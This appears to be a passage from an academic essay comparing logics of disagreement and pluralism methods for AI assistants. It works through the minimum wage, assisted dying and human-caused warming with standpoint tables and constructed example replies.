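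It therefore helps to record two claims, where "noticeably" means by enough for a good study to detect:

| Standpoint | A higher minimum wage reduces employment at all | It reduces employment noticeably |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive theory | asserts | leaves open |
| Monopsony theory | leaves open | leaves open |
| Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's reanalysis | asserts | asserts |
| Dube's comparison of states | leaves open | denies |

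Dube's comparison did not find an effect, but its margin of error includes a loss of 3%, so it leaves the first claim open.

### Is it wrong to help a terminally ill adult to die?

Suppose a mentally competent adult has weeks to live, is suffering in ways that doctors cannot relieve, and repeatedly asks for help to die. A doctor could give her a lethal drug or stop a treatment that is keeping her alive. Many people judge these two acts differently.

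In its 1980 declaration on euthanasia, the Catholic Church taught that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, even one who asks to die. But patients may refuse burdensome treatment, and they may take painkillers that could shorten their lives, because they foresee an earlier death without intending it. The philosopher James Rachels had attacked the related distinction between killing and letting die in 1975. He imagined one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and lets him drown. Rachels thought the two equally bad. A Catholic can agree, since both men intended the boy's death.

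Six philosophers, including John Rawls and Robert Nozick, defended the patient's choice in a brief to the US Supreme Court, published in 1997. They argued that competent people have a right to make such decisions by their own convictions about what makes life valuable. One objection is that this argument doesn't depend on illness, so it seems to cover a healthy thirty-year-old. The philosophers answered that a state may stop people who would probably be grateful later.

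For a utilitarian, the answer depends on how much suffering and happiness remain, so better palliative care could change it. Pain is often not the main reason patients request assisted dying. In Oregon, where it has been legal since 1997, about nine in ten patients who use the law mention losing their autonomy, and about three in ten mention pain or the fear of it.

Jains honour *sallekhanā*, in which a person close to death gradually stops eating. They distinguish it from suicide because the person is supposed to act without passion. Giving someone a lethal drug would still be violence by ordinary Jain standards.

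Some disability-rights campaigners oppose assisted dying laws because ill people may ask to die when they feel they are a burden. Someone can oppose a law for this reason without condemning what a doctor does in one clear case.

| Standpoint | Giving her a lethal drug is wrong | Stopping a burdensome treatment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic teaching | asserts | denies |
| Jain ethics | asserts | denies |
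| Utilitarianism | denies | denies |
| Patient's choice | denies | denies |
| Concern about pressure | leaves open | leaves open |

### The values and the replies

The values follow directly from the two tables of standpoints. For the plurivalent set, *i* means that a standpoint leaves the claim open.

| Claim | Ganeri's values | FDE value | Plurivalent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher minimum wage reduces employment at all | t, u | t | {t, i} |
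| It reduces employment noticeably | t, f, u | b | {t, f, i} |
| Giving her a lethal drug is wrong | t, f, u | b | {t, f, i} |
| Stopping a burdensome treatment is wrong | f, u | f | {f, i} |

The second and third rows are identical, so none of the three logics distinguishes the economists' dispute from the moral one. Two of the four standpoints leave the first claim open, but FDE still gives it t because a source that takes no side adds nothing to Belnap's record. Ganeri's system records these undecided standpoints with a u.

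An assistant would have to turn these values into sentences. Here are constructed replies to "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?":

| Method | Constructed reply |
|---|---|
| Indexed logics | Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's analysis of past increases shows job losses, especially in restaurants. Dube's comparison of 30 states that raised their minimum with 20 that didn't shows no noticeable loss. Theory allows either result, depending on how much power employers have over pay. |
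| Overton pluralism | Some economists think it costs jobs, mostly among the least skilled. Others think that increases of the usual size cost few jobs or none. Others think it depends on how high the new minimum is compared with local pay. |
| Steerable pluralism (the user chose competitive theory) | On the competitive view, yes. When workers cost more, employers hire fewer of them, use more machines, and sell less because their prices go up. |
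| Balanced approval | Supporters of a higher minimum wage point to states where pay rose without a noticeable loss of restaurant jobs. Opponents point to studies that found losses, and worry most about the least skilled. People can reasonably disagree about whether higher pay is worth that risk. |

The indexed reply is the easiest to check because it names the research. Adding the median from Dube and Zipperer's review would improve it, since a user who reads about two conflicting studies may not guess that most estimates are small.

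The last reply follows the format that Stray and colleagues used for balanced replies, shortened to three sentences. Only a survey could show whether both sides would approve of it. The user asked whether jobs disappear, but the reply ends by discussing whether the policy is worthwhile. This shift is hard to avoid because the method needs two opposing groups, and Stray and colleagues defined theirs by whether people support a $15 federal minimum wage. Mentioning the other side can still be useful. One of their participants liked a reply from Gemini because it pointed out that a higher minimum wage could also hurt people, which the participant had not realised.

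For "Is it wrong to help a terminally ill adult to die?", the replies might be:

| Method | Constructed reply |
|---|---|
| Indexed logics | According to Catholic teaching, giving a lethal drug is wrong because nobody may intentionally end an innocent life. On a view that puts the patient's own choice first, it isn't wrong. Both views allow her to refuse a burdensome treatment. |
| Overton pluralism | Some people think it is wrong because it is killing. Others think it is a kindness or a right. Others would accept it only with strong protection against pressure. |
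| Steerable pluralism (the user chose utilitarianism) | On a utilitarian view, it isn't wrong if it spares her more suffering than the happiness she would lose, counting the effects on other people. If good care could make her last weeks worth living, helping her die early would probably be wrong. |
| Balanced approval | Supporters believe that a dying person should be able to choose a peaceful death. Opponents believe that life deserves protection until its natural end, and that ill people may feel pressure to die. Both sides want dying people to receive good care. |

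The indexed reply can mention what the two views share because the record includes a second claim. The user can then accept that patients may refuse treatment and concentrate on whether intending a death is worse than foreseeing it. The balanced reply also ends with something both sides want, good care for the dying, but that doesn't help her decide about the drug.

### Should the minimum wage be raised?

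Whether a government should raise the minimum wage depends on a factual premise and a value premise. Suppose an assistant takes the claim that higher minimum wages eliminate jobs from Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez. It takes the principle that a government should never put some low-paid people out of work to raise the pay of others from an essay on ethics. It then concludes that the government should not raise the minimum wage. The argument is valid, but the economists didn't defend the principle and the essay has no evidence about jobs. A user would reasonably think that someone had defended the whole argument.

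In Ganeri's system, the conclusion follows only if one standpoint includes both premises. FDE and the plurivalent logic are too strict. They block the conclusion because the factual premise is disputed, even for an economist who accepts both premises. An assistant can keep the argument by making acceptance of both premises a condition: "If you accept this evidence of job losses and also think protecting those jobs matters more than raising pay, you should oppose an increase."

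Changing either premise can change the answer:

| | Few or no jobs disappear | A noticeable number disappear |
|---|---|---|
| **Raising low pay matters more** | Raise it | Raise it if the gains are large enough |
| **Keeping entry-level jobs matters more** | No objection on this ground | Don't raise it |

By Dube and Zipperer's median, if average pay rises by 10%, the total earnings of low-wage workers, including those who lose their jobs, rise by about 10% × (1 − 0.13), or 8.7%. Whether to support the increase still depends heavily on the value premise. Someone who cares about the total would support it, while someone who gives priority to the people who lose their jobs might still oppose it.

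Disputes over the minimum wage now seem to be about values as well as predictions. The economist Milton Friedman thought in 1953 that they were mostly about predictions, since everyone wanted a living wage for all, as the Cato Institute recounts. But in a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by the Napolitan News Service (2026), 44% said raising the minimum wage was more important, and 43% said increasing the number of entry-level jobs was. The poll is imperfect evidence about values, because some of the first group may believe that a higher minimum does not reduce the number of jobs.

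Experts can also disagree about a policy's effects and still lean toward supporting it. In 2013 the Clark Center asked its economists two questions about a $9 federal minimum wage. They were almost evenly divided on whether low-skilled workers would find it noticeably harder to get jobs, with 34% agreeing and 32% disagreeing. But 47% thought the policy desirable and only 11% thought it wasn't.

Both sides of a debate can draw premises from the same source. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2021 that a $15 federal minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift almost 1 million people out of poverty, according to the Star Tribune's *A new consensus on the minimum wage?* (2021). A reader who accepts both figures still has to decide which matters more.

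### Human-caused warming as a control

Humans are the main cause of recent global warming. The evidence has settled this question, so a good method should not present it as open. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attributed essentially all of the roughly 1.1 °C of warming since the late nineteenth century to human activity. If the sun were responsible, both the lower and upper atmosphere should have warmed, but the upper atmosphere has cooled.

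Suppose an assistant's store contains climate physics and satellite measurements, which both support the claim, and a third standpoint that attributes warming to the sun. Ganeri's values are t and f, the FDE value is b, and the plurivalent set is {t, f}. All three logics treat the claim as disputed, and FDE gives it the same value as the claim that a higher minimum wage noticeably reduces employment. Without the third standpoint, the values are t, t and {t}, so including one standpoint changes the result, as with the flat Earth.

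Overton pluralism has the same weakness if public support is enough to make an answer reasonable. Steerable pluralism is safer here because the label distinguishes a report of the view that the sun is to blame from the assistant's own answer.

Balanced approval could do worst on the empirical question of what is causing global warming. People who deny the human cause would object to the accurate answer. "Humans and natural cycles both play a part" might win more equal approval while misleading everyone about how large each part is. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing.

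Adding established findings to every standpoint fixes the indexed methods. The view that the sun is the main cause of warming conflicts with measurements of the upper atmosphere, so the assistant can exclude it and say plainly that humans are the main cause. No established finding rules out Dube's conclusion or Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's, or the Catholic or utilitarian view of assisted dying, so those disputes rightly stay open.

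### What each method keeps and loses

The table compares the methods without additions such as a list of findings. "Safe inference" means that an assistant can draw conclusions without attributing to anyone a claim they don't hold or deriving a claim from a contradiction.

| Method | Reasons | Strength of support | Conflict or ignorance | A verdict | Safe inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganeri's logic | Kept if the store records each standpoint's claims | Lost | Kept, if irrelevant standpoints are left out | Only within a standpoint | Kept within each standpoint, though its holders may reject some consequences |
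| FDE | Lost | Lost | Kept, as b and n | Lost on disputed claims | Partly kept: explosion fails, but claims from rival sources can be joined |
| Plurivalent logic | Lost | Lost | Kept, as {t, f} and {i} | Lost on disputed claims | Partly kept, with the same fault as FDE |
| Overton pluralism | Kept if the reply gives them | Lost unless the reply states it | Lost unless the reply states it | Lost | No rule |
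| Steerable pluralism | Kept for the chosen view | Lost | Lost | Kept for the chosen view | Kept if the model stays within that view |
| Balanced approval | Kept for the two sides | Lost | Lost | Usually lost | No rule |
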